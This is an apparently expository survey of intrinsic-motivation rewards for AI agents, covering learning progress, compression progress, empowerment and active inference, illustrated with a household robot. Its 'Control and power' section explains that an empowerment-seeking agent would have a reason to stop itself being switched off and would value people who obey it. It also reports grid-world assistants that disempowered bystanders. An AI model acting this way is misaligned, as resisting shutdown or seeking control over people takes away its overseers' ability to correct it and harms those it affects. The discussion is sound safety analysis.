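If the confidence module learns slowly, its estimate averages over many observations, so one lucky guess about static barely changes it. The same paper suggests a shortcut, tracking how far the world model's predictions shift. Static pushes a prediction up about as often as down, so the average shift is close to zero.

Schmidhuber tested the confidence module in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than when the agent explored at random.

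### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the reward in terms of data compression. The agent stores its whole history h of observations and actions, and a program p compresses it. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that p needs for the history, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise the number of bits would change simply because the history had grown.

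Suppose the robot has 1,000 readings from a warning light that flashes on and off. Until its compressor finds a pattern, storing them takes 1,000 bits. If the compressor learns that the readings alternate and can store that rule in 20 bits, the robot earns a one-time reward of 980 bits. It earns nothing from a record of 1,000 coin flips, which takes 1,000 bits however long the robot studies it, or from 1,000 readings in a dark room, which take almost no bits from the start. Schmidhuber calls both darkness and white noise boring.

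What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical predictor, although a short program can generate them. An agent that can search for programs could therefore earn a large reward from data that a weaker agent would ignore as noise.

The formula also requires a lot of computation, because both compressors must process everything the agent has ever observed. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to the discovery.

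### Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot

The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan had their robot measure progress by comparing errors only within the same kind of activity. Suppose it had compared each error with the one before, regardless of activity. Turning from the static to the wall would then have counted as progress, because its error would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.02 although it had learned nothing.

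Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017), in *Motivated Cognition*, describe the resulting Playground Experiment. A four-legged robot sat on an infant's play mat with several objects and a second, "adult" robot nearby. It had a set of basic movements, each with adjustable settings, which it could combine into a very large number of actions. The learning system worked in four steps:

1. A prediction module learned what would follow from each action in each sensory state.
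2. A second module divided the space of states and actions into regions, placing the boundaries so that the regions differed as much as possible in how learnable they were.
3. The same module tracked the prediction errors in each region and calculated how fast they were falling.
4. The robot chose a region at random, with a probability proportional to its recent rate of improvement.

The random choice matters because the robot may later make progress in a region where it makes none now, and it would miss that progress if it never went back.

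The robot progressed from simpler activities to more complex ones and discovered a primitive vocal exchange with the other robot. Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate this order with error curves for four activities. The robot avoids the activity it already predicts and the one that is too hard. It starts with the activity whose error falls fastest, and when that curve flattens, it switches to the one whose error falls more slowly. In a separate study of hand-eye coordination, a robot with this system learned much faster than robots that explored at random or sought the greatest uncertainty.

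According to the ugly duckling theorem, nothing can stand out unless some features are weighted more than others. In the second step, this weighting comes from the robot's own learning, and no outsider has to label the regions. But the designers chose the movements, the objects and the companion, and a play mat holds mostly things that somebody considered worth a child's attention.

### Spurious progress from a coin

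The simplest measure of progress is how much the error on one observation falls after the model trains on it. This measure can reward a robot even when its model has become slightly worse. Suppose the model predicts q = 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads counting as 1, and moves q a tenth of the way towards each result. If the coin lands heads, q rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the robot receives a reward of 0.0475. But the model's average error on the coin has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525.

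The next flip produces another reward. Each update moves this learner's prediction a tenth of the way to the latest result, so the squared error on that result falls to 0.9² = 81 per cent of what it was. The supposed progress is therefore always 19 per cent of the squared prediction error, so the reward is just a scaled-down version of prediction-error curiosity. Neural networks don't follow such an exact rule, but they too can fit an observation they have just seen without learning anything general.

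### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the current model on an observation it has not yet trained on. They compare its error with an estimate of what the previous version's error would have been. A separate network, the error model g, learns that estimate from a queue of recent errors. If ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error, the reward for taking action a after observation o is

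r = g(o, a) − ε

On static, g learns the average error. The actual error varies above and below that average, so the rewards cancel out over time. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

Hou and colleagues proved that, if the noise has a simple bell-shaped distribution, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information about its environment. They also showed that g must estimate an average, because a comparison with a single earlier version of the model can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something.

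In the first test, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that explicitly estimates noise took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits until then.

Agents then explored a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both, 1,434 and 1,340 respectively. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

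Other methods also did better than Learning Progress Monitoring in the noise-free version of the car-in-a-valley test. Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5 per cent of the bins, while a method that rewards disagreement among several world models covered 91.2 per cent. With the noise action available, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 67.0 per cent and the disagreement method 61.0 per cent. On Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. When the researchers added noise to Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had led on the noise-free version scored zero.

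### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang instead start from the total fall in error across everything the agent has observed so far. Calculating this at every step would mean re-testing the model on all those observations. But if the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation goes from 0.80 to 0.50, then to 0.30, and ends at 0.10. The improvements of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 add up to 0.70, which is the first error minus the last. Each visit therefore contributes the error at that visit minus the fully trained model's error.

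Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a small network called the critic estimates it. The critic trains on the world model's error just after each update. The reward is

r = (current error) − (critic's estimate of the final error)

For static, the two terms become equal, so the reward disappears. Learning the size of an error is easier than learning what will happen next, so the critic can be accurate long before the world model is.

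The test used a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. Each agent started in the random half, next to the boundary, and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's average error on the left half over five runs, and the share of time the agents spent there late in training.

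| Reward | Final error | Late time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| True final error supplied by the researchers | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
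| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

Rewarding one-step improvement worked worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to spurious rewards on random cells, which arise because a single observation is unreliable. They add that random movement is unusually effective in this grid, which has no walls and a learnable half beside the starting cell. Their one-step reward is also cruder than that of the 1991 system, which used its confidence module to average errors.

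The critic's estimate for random cells came within 5 per cent of the true value after about 400 steps. If the estimate there is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps returning and each visit corrects the estimate. An overestimate for something learnable but slow to learn may be harder to correct, because the reward vanishes and the agent has little reason to return.

Bhaskara and Wang's explanation of the other results is incomplete. They say visit counting did badly because it kept sending agents to random cells. But later in the experiment, those agents spent more time in the learnable half than agents that moved randomly, and still had more than twice their error. The experiment also used only one small grid, so it shows that a learned noise estimate can work, but not that it will work with a camera in a living room.

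### Do people track learning progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. The monsters' features determined the answer in three of the families, by rules of increasing difficulty, and the answer was random in the fourth. After 15 practice turns with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the others no goal.

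They modelled the attraction of each family as a weighted sum of two numbers:

U = w₁ × (share of recent guesses that were correct) + w₂ × (recent change in that share)

The second number is learning progress, measured over the last 15 turns with that family. A model using both numbers fitted the choices of over 70 per cent of players better than a model using either one alone, whether or not the players expected a test.

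Players who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, compared with 23 per cent for other players. Trying to learn drew people towards the activity where they made the most mistakes, much as rewarding prediction error draws an agent to static. Following progress seems to protect against this. Of the players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out mistakes.

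These groups were not assigned at random, so the difference may partly come from differences between the people in them. The average weight on progress was also close to zero, at 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so many players must have moved away from families where they were improving. The results show that progress influences people's choices, but they don't show that most people seek it.

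Other experiments found a more consistent attraction to learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were learning more from it. When they switched, they favoured sequences that looked new and from which they expected to learn. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found preferences for both learning progress and novelty in 102 children who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding.

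### No single best reward

People may combine several signals because no single signal works everywhere. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in networks of rooms and corridors. They did not test learning progress. The closest of the six was information gain, which rewards an agent for how much each observation changes its model.

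The researchers scored the agents on finding every place, building an accurate model and visiting all places equally often. Across 135 types of environment, information gain was the best single reward for the first two aims and novelty for the third. Novelty-seeking agents were among the best at discovering places arranged in a line, but among the worst when the places branched like a tree, because they followed one branch and missed the others. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three aims in every type of environment.

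Each of these aims is a form of good exploration, but an agent could visit every room and model it accurately without treating any room as more important than another.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Learning progress can also determine which goals an agent adopts. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks where an agent's objectives could come from if nobody supplies them. He proposes that they come from a higher-level objective, called a subjective function, that depends on the agent's own state.

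In his main example, the agent picks a state g as its goal and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state. It keeps an estimate V̂ of how much of this reward it will collect, while V is the amount it would actually collect. The differences between the reward it expects and the reward it gets, added up over time, come to

U = V − V̂

Gershman calls this the expected prediction error and proposes that the agent choose goals for which this error is high. These are goals at which the agent will do better than it currently expects.

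| Goal | Current estimate V̂ | Actual value V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charging dock | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Press the lamp switch from across the room | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Touch the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the lamp. Once it has learned how reliably it can press the switch, U falls to zero and it moves on. Declaring every state rewarding would not help it cheat, because its estimates would soon catch up. The sign of the error also matters, so the robot seeks only pleasant surprises, whereas an agent drawn to any large error might seek unpleasant ones too.

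Gershman offers no experiments and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. One obstacle is that the agent must guess how much too low its own estimate is, and if it knew that, it could correct the estimate.

The goals themselves remain arbitrary. Gershman illustrates this with the Guinness Book of World Records, which lists a man who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds. For the household robot, "smoke reading at 50" is as valid a goal as "lamp on", and it is attractive if the robot doesn't yet know how easily it could reach that reading. Gershman notes that animals that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive long, but no such selection has removed harmful goals from the robot.

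### Pebbles and smoke

A robot rewarded for learning progress can favour unimportant changes over important ones. Suppose a child leaves pebbles on the living-room floor. Each pebble rolls a little differently, and for weeks the robot gets slightly better at predicting where the next one will stop. Meanwhile, a cable smoulders behind the sofa, and the smoke reading rises by one point a minute. The robot predicts each reading almost perfectly by adding one to the last. Because these predictions can't improve further, the robot gets no reward for monitoring the smoke and returns to the pebbles.

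Schmidhuber's framework allows for an external reward, which the agent adds to its curiosity reward. A penalty for fires would make the smoke matter, but the ranking would then come from the penalty. He defends curiosity as a useful addition by assuming that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. He acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat."

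A fire offers a great deal to learn, so a curious robot would not ignore one for long. But as with rewards for surprise, the robot would gain by staying near the fire, and it would learn less if it put the fire out early.

Using the absolute value of learning progress could help with detection. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula can make exploration less efficient, and that the size of a change in performance should count whether performance improves or worsens. If the smoke began to rise in an unfamiliar way, the robot's predictions would get worse. Ordinary learning progress would then be negative and push the robot away, while its absolute value would draw the robot closer. But a radio that switched to an unfamiliar kind of music would also draw the robot closer, so the robot would detect a change without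 knowing whether it was dangerous.

Learning progress also ranks repeatable activities more naturally than single events. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a curious agent as one that seems to have already met its needs for food and safety. Learning progress works well for deciding what such an agent should practise next, but poorly for deciding when it should stop because of a danger such as a fire.

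### How progress ranks the five changes

After a month in the living room, the robot's ranking would depend on how its designer measures progress.

| Change | Averaged learning progress | One-step improvement | Error above the critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | Near zero: the robot knows the rhythm and can't learn the gusts | High while the draught is irregular | Near zero |
| Radio hisses | Near zero on average | High | High at first, then near zero |
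| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | Small, while the robot learns when breakfast is | Small | Small |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | High until the robot has learned the switch | High for the first few presses | High until the robot has learned the switch |

With a good measure of progress, the lamp ranks first and the smoke second, well ahead of the curtain. This is closer to a householder's ranking than the one prediction error produces, but the smoke ranks second because the robot is still learning the breakfast routine. Once the robot has learned that toast raises the smoke reading at about eight o'clock, the smoke drops to the same level as the battery and the curtain. A rise from 2 to 3 at three in the morning would be a single failed prediction, and the robot would have no series of earlier attempts to show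 whether it could improve.

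## Rewarding control over the surroundings

A change can also matter to an agent because the agent can cause it. Under this proposal, the lamp matters more than the curtain because the robot turned it on by pressing the switch. The lamp still matters more after the robot has learned how the switch works, when rewards for surprise and learning progress would have dropped to zero. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv quantified this idea as empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action can determine its later sensor readings.

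### Empowerment in bits

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. If s is the agent's current situation, A its action and S′ the situation that follows, its empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A;S′|s)

The mutual information, here the number of bits that the action reveals about what follows, depends on how often the agent picks each action, so the definition takes the highest value that any set of probabilities p(a|s) can reach. It also equals a difference between two entropies:

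I(A;S′|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s)

H(S′|s) is large when many different situations can follow. H(S′|A,s) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and subtracting it removes the variety that the agent did not choose.

Suppose the robot stands on a tiled floor and can move up, down, left or right. On an open tile, the four moves lead to four different tiles, so if the robot picks each move equally often, the action carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the robot where it is, so only three outcomes are possible. Picking all four moves equally often would keep the robot in place half the time and give 1.5 bits. If it bumps into the walls less often, so that each outcome has a probability of one third, it gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This is the maximum, and therefore the corner's empowerment. An agent with empowerment as its reward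 will therefore leave the corner for the open floor.

### The television gets a remote control

Random static adds nothing to empowerment. The next frame is very uncertain, but it is just as uncertain when the robot's action is known, so the two entropies cancel. Even the remote control that trapped Burda and colleagues' curious agents would add little, because it switched to a random channel. The agent could choose only whether to press it, which adds at most 1 bit.

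A remote with 16 numbered buttons gives the robot log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment, twice as much as the open floor. An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore stay in front of the television and keep switching channels. Belikov describes the same trap with a switch that has many settings, and compares it to the pull of computer games, which also give immediate and predictable feedback. A notebook would have the same effect, because if the robot can write any of 32 symbols, each one it writes at random carries 5 bits into its future observations.

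Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this and suggests making energy scarce instead. Each action would use some charge, and a low charge would make the motors unreliable or disable some actions. Empowerment would then fall as the battery ran down, giving the agent a reason to leave its toy and recharge.

### Estimating empowerment with an inverse model

An agent with a camera can't list every possible next image and its probability. Belikov explains a common way round this, which starts from the same mutual information written in terms of actions:

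I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s)

The agent knows H(A|s), because its own policy π sets the probability of each action. To estimate the other term, it trains an inverse model q(a|s,s′), like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Predicting the action is usually easier than predicting the next situation, because a robot has far fewer possible actions than possible images. The reward for each step is

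r = log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s)

Suppose the robot presses each of the 16 buttons equally often, so that log₂ π is −4. If the inverse model identifies the button with certainty from the picture, the reward is 0 + 4 = 4 bits. If it gives the correct button a probability of one half, the reward is 3 bits. When the robot faces static, the model can only guess, giving each button a probability of 1/16, and the reward is zero.

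On average, this reward is a lower bound on the true empowerment. An imperfect inverse model lowers the reward by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the model's estimates, which is never negative. The agent's policy can lower it further. A robot that presses only buttons 3 and 7 can earn at most 1 bit, although the remote offers 4 bits. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) warns that estimates based on the current policy can be a very weak bound. The paper's own estimator uses recorded data to search for the policy with the most control.

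Continuous actions can make empowerment infinite, as when an arm can move to any angle and the sensors read that angle exactly. Designers avoid this by limiting the range of movement and adding noise. The amount of noise they choose helps determine how many bits of empowerment the arm adds compared with a switch.

### Houses, tools and a ball

For years, researchers studied empowerment mainly in small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to larger ones by measuring control in terms of skills instead of single actions. A skill is a whole way of behaving that can react to events. One part of the system learns skills with distinguishable results and estimates how many bits of information the choice of skill gives about the future. Another part learns to move to places where that estimate is high.

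In a version of Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making tools, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per attempt without any reward from the game. The best previously reported exploration method unlocked about 5.5. The agent gathered materials, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, because dying would end its control over its surroundings. Early in training, it built a shelter out of plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting.

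Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent can also gain control over its health by learning to lower it. In their experiments with a simulated four-legged "ant", changing which variables counted changed the ant's behaviour, even though its body and the physics stayed the same. The ant walked to the centre of its arena and stayed there when all 42 of the simulation's variables counted, but it went to a ball when only the ball's position counted.

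### Keeping only what actions affect

An agent can also use control to filter what it perceives. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) filmed a robot arm in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. Their system took two images several steps apart and predicted the first action the arm took between them, while a bottleneck limited how much information the system could keep. The system kept the arm's position and discarded the background. A version that used images only one step apart failed to distinguish three arm positions that were far apart.

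Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, tested a one-step version on a picture of two dots, one that the actions moved and one that wandered at random. The encoder could use 64 dimensions but used essentially two, enough for the controlled dot's position, and ignored the other dot. They also trained it on a moving, turning triangle. A decoder could redraw the triangle sharply when the actions included rotation, but produced a blob averaged over all orientations when the triangle turned at random.

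Harder distractions can still make this method fail. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. Their own world model splits its representation into a controllable part, which must help to identify the action, and a second part, which training discourages from carrying action information. The planner uses only the controllable part. The table gives success rates for moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher) and pushing a block into place (PushT).

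| World model | Reacher, plain | Reacher, rectangles | PushT, plain | PushT, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action filter | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Ivashkov and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Byrd and colleagues' divided model | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The divided model held up best on Reacher, but it did not come first on any of the four plain tasks. It did better on PushT with the rectangles than without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that, because the plain task contains nothing uncontrollable, some useful information about the block ended up in the part that the planner ignores.

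Something can also appear controllable because it happens to coincide with the agent's actions. If a street lamp comes on every evening just as a robot returns to its dock, the two events will be strongly linked in the robot's log. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) breaks such links by making the agent act at random for a while and keeping only the sensor channels whose behaviour changes. In the hardest version of one reaching task, an agent that used this filter earned an average score of 907, compared with 8 for an agent that used every channel and 925 for an agent that the researchers gave the correct channels. On one walking task, however, the agent with the filter scored 792 and the agent with every channel scored 902. The method also requires random actions, which are easier to allow in a simulation than in a home.

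### Cars, horizons and doorways

Like the inverse-model features used for curiosity, filters based on control can leave out things that affect the agent but that it can't control, such as a car approaching a robot that is crossing the road. Byrd and colleagues assume that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones, and acknowledge that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption. Lamb and colleagues want to keep obstacles that block a robot arm, but their proof requires that the outside world never affects the controllable part and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A house fire violates both conditions, because it affects things the agent controls and does permanent damage. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) also concedes that some relevant variables are not controllable. Ivashkov and colleagues call it "a feature rather than a bug" that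 their method may discard information that other tasks need.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to the agent's own concepts, which may give the agent a reason to represent things it can't control. A concept is worth keeping if it expands what the agent will be able to model and plan, so a robot could keep a concept of rain because it helps with planning, even though the robot can't stop the rain.

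If the robot looks far enough ahead, rewarding empowerment handles the car better than the filters do, because a collision would end the robot's control over everything. If the car is five seconds away and the robot counts only what it can do in the next two, the road and the pavement get the same reward. A short horizon can also miss control that the agent has. In an example from Belikov, a signal comes on after two steps if the agent's two yes-or-no actions differ. Neither action alone gives any information about the signal, so adding up one-step empowerment gives 0 bits, but the two actions together determine the signal completely, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

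Empowerment also gives an agent little reason to use its options. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) points out that empowerment counts actions the agent could take, whether or not it takes them. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a maze with two rooms, where empowerment is highest in the doorway because the agent can easily reach both rooms. An agent could stand there indefinitely without entering either. The ant similarly stayed in the centre of its arena until Ji and colleagues' system switched it to a skill. The system chose that skill at random, so the objective did not favour any destination.

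### Control and power

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents empowerment as a way to unify apparently different drives, including staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang. Seeking control for its own sake therefore looks much like seeking power. AI safety researchers already worry that agents with other goals will seek power as a means to those goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping options open. More control is always better for an empowerment-seeking agent, whereas an agent that wants coffee has no further use for power once it has the coffee.

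The formula also treats people as part of the surroundings. Belikov describes two agents that exchange messages. Each gains control if the other's replies are predictable. Similarly, a person who reliably obeys 16 commands gives the robot 4 bits of control, as much as the television does, and a person who ignores the robot gives it none. An agent that anticipates being switched off would have a reason to prevent it, since an inactive agent has no control.

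How dangerous it is for an agent to seek control depends on what it can affect and how far ahead it looks. The ant seeks as much control as its arena allows, and this poses no threat to anyone. The same objective leads to the kind of power-seeking that worries safety researchers once the agent can influence people and its own off switch.

Some researchers propose that AI should increase human power instead of its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures that power by the range of goals people can attain. An assistant with this objective needs to know what would leave a person with more choices, but not what that person wants.

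Yang and colleagues tested how such help affects a bystander. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant's reward was the user's empowerment over the next three steps. This assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, compared with one that acted at random, in 27 to 56 per cent of the worlds, depending on its abilities. In one world, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal.

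Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did more harm when they had greater abilities. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of worlds, compared with 27 per cent for the empowerment-based assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-based assistant's calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

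They then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations and uses ideas from welfare theory to combine their power fairly. Any such rule depends on a view about fairness, because measuring empowerment in bits doesn't determine whose control should count for more.

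### How control ranks the five changes

Empowerment scores situations, so it can rank a change either by how much of it the robot can choose, in bits, or by how much it affects the robot's later control. Suppose the robot can press the lamp switch and drive to its dock but can't reach the curtain or the radio. It also knows that smoke can precede a fire that would destroy the robot.

| Change | Bits the robot can choose in the next second | Effect on its control over the next few hours |
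|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | 0 | None |
| Radio hisses | 0 | None |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Near 0 | Serious if it can't reach the dock in time |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | 0 | Total loss if a fire follows |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | 1 | None, since it can press again |

Over one second the lamp ranks first and the smoke is level with the curtain. Over several hours the smoke ranks first and the battery second, which is close to a householder's ranking. But the robot ranks the smoke highly only because a fire would destroy the robot. A rise in carbon monoxide, which can kill a family without harming a machine, would rank level with the curtain.

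If the robot learned to work the toaster, it could choose between smoke and clear air, and that choice would be worth up to 1 bit of empowerment. Empowerment would reward the ability to fill the kitchen with smoke as much as the ability to keep the air clear.

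## Active inference: preferences written as expectations

Unlike empowerment, active inference gives an agent a reason to prefer clear air to smoke, by treating clear air as what the agent expects. The agent has a probability distribution over its own observations, called a prior preference, in which clear air is likely and thick smoke is very unlikely. It acts to make its observations match this distribution.

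The idea comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general account of living things. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and the principle treats these as the conditions the organism expects. *Active inference goes to school* gives the example of body temperature, which in a human is probably 37°C. The brain predicts its sensory input and generates actions that keep the body close to the states it expects.

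Surprise here means surprisal, the negative log probability of an observation. Some curious agents receive it as a reward, but an active inference agent tries to keep it low. Surprisal is often too hard to calculate exactly, so the agent minimizes free energy, which is never smaller than surprisal. It can do this by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. A robot that expected a smoke reading of 2 and gets a 3 can conclude that somebody is making toast, or it can open a window to lower the reading.

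### The dark room

An agent that avoids surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unpredictable happens in one. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room brings the entropy H(s), which measures how varied the sensory input is, close to zero. But under the principle, an agent minimizes H(s|m), the average surprise relative to its model m. If a robot's model gives a lit picture a probability of 0.9 and a black picture 0.1, each black picture has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, while each lit one has only 0.11. Friston adds that cave-dwelling species don't find darkness surprising, because evolution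 has fitted them to expect it.

The reply works only if the agent keeps expecting light. An ordinary forecasting model would soon learn that the room is dark, and the surprise would disappear. The agent therefore needs some expectations that experience does not simply overwrite.

Thornton had a further objection, that an agent free to use any model could do almost anything in the name of reducing surprise. He imagined four robot cameras at a football match, each with a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its picture:

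- One explains colours by light falling on solid objects. It is mildly surprised and moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob, crashing into a barrier on the way.
- One judges pixels by the statistics of the image. It finds blobs normal and does nothing.
- One expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture. Plain pink surprises it, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
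- One models the world much as people do. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston answered that only one of these models would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objected that this assumes the robots have a job and a period over which to average. Friston replied that the job is to keep free energy low over time, because whatever keeps it low lasts longer. He accepted that this is close to a tautology and compared it to natural selection.

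The reply answers the dark-room objection. It also suggests that natural selection sets animals' expectations, since creatures suited to airless rooms would have left no descendants. But the household robot's expectations still have to come from a designer or from simulated evolution.

### Expected free energy

To choose an action, the agent has to judge observations it has not made yet. It calculates an expected free energy G for each action and favours the action with the lowest value. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give a formula that amounts to

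G(a) = −E[ln p*(o)] − I(s;o|a)

Here o is the next observation and s is the hidden state of the world that produces it, such as the position of a cat the robot can't see. The prior preference is p*(o), and E averages over the observations the agent predicts if it takes action a. The preference term −E[ln p*(o)] is large when the agent predicts observations it does not prefer. The information term I(s;o|a) is the mutual information between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Sweeney and colleagues also call this term salience, although it measures only information.

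The preference p* is separate from the agent's forecast. A robot in a burning kitchen can correctly predict a smoke reading of 50 even though p* gives that reading almost no probability.

Suppose the robot can leave the living room dark or switch on the lamp. The cat is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the room. In the dark the camera shows only black, but with the lamp on it shows where the cat is. Seeing the cat gives the robot ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The table lists preferences in the order black picture, cat on the left, cat on the right.

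| Prior preference | G for the dark room | G for the lit room | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 − 0 = 1.10 | 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41 | Lit |
| Peaked on light: 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.30 − 0 = 2.30 | 0.80 − 0.69 = 0.11 | Lit |
| Peaked on darkness: 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22 − 0 = 0.22 | 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 | Dark |

With the flat preference, only the information term separates the two rooms. Once the robot knows where the cat is, that term drops to zero and both rooms score 1.10, so the robot no longer has a reason to keep the lamp on. With a peaked preference, the robot still favours one room after it has nothing left to learn. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws the same distinction. Without preferences, an agent that minimizes free energy achieves only a good fit between its model and the world, and a person leaves the dark room because of their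 preferences.

Even a flat preference depends on how the designer counts the possible observations. The table treats the two positions of the cat as separate outcomes, which gives light a total probability of 2/3. If the designer instead gives "dark" and "lit" one half each and splits the lit half between the two positions, the dark room scores 0.69. The lit room also scores 0.69 (1.39 − 0.69), so the robot has no reason to touch the switch.

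The information term filters out some noise. If the model attributes radio static to the receiver, the static carries no information about any hidden state, so its information value is zero. But if the model treats the result of a fair coin flip as a hidden state, each flip creates 0.69 nats of uncertainty and looking at the coin removes it. A robot with a flat preference could therefore keep flipping and looking forever.

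The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−γG(a)), where π₀ represents its habits and γ sets how strongly it favours actions with low G, so it does not always pick the action with the lowest G. If the robot with the flat preference over the three pictures has no prior habit, it switches on the lamp two times out of three when γ = 1 and 97 per cent of the time when γ = 5.

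### A reward under another name

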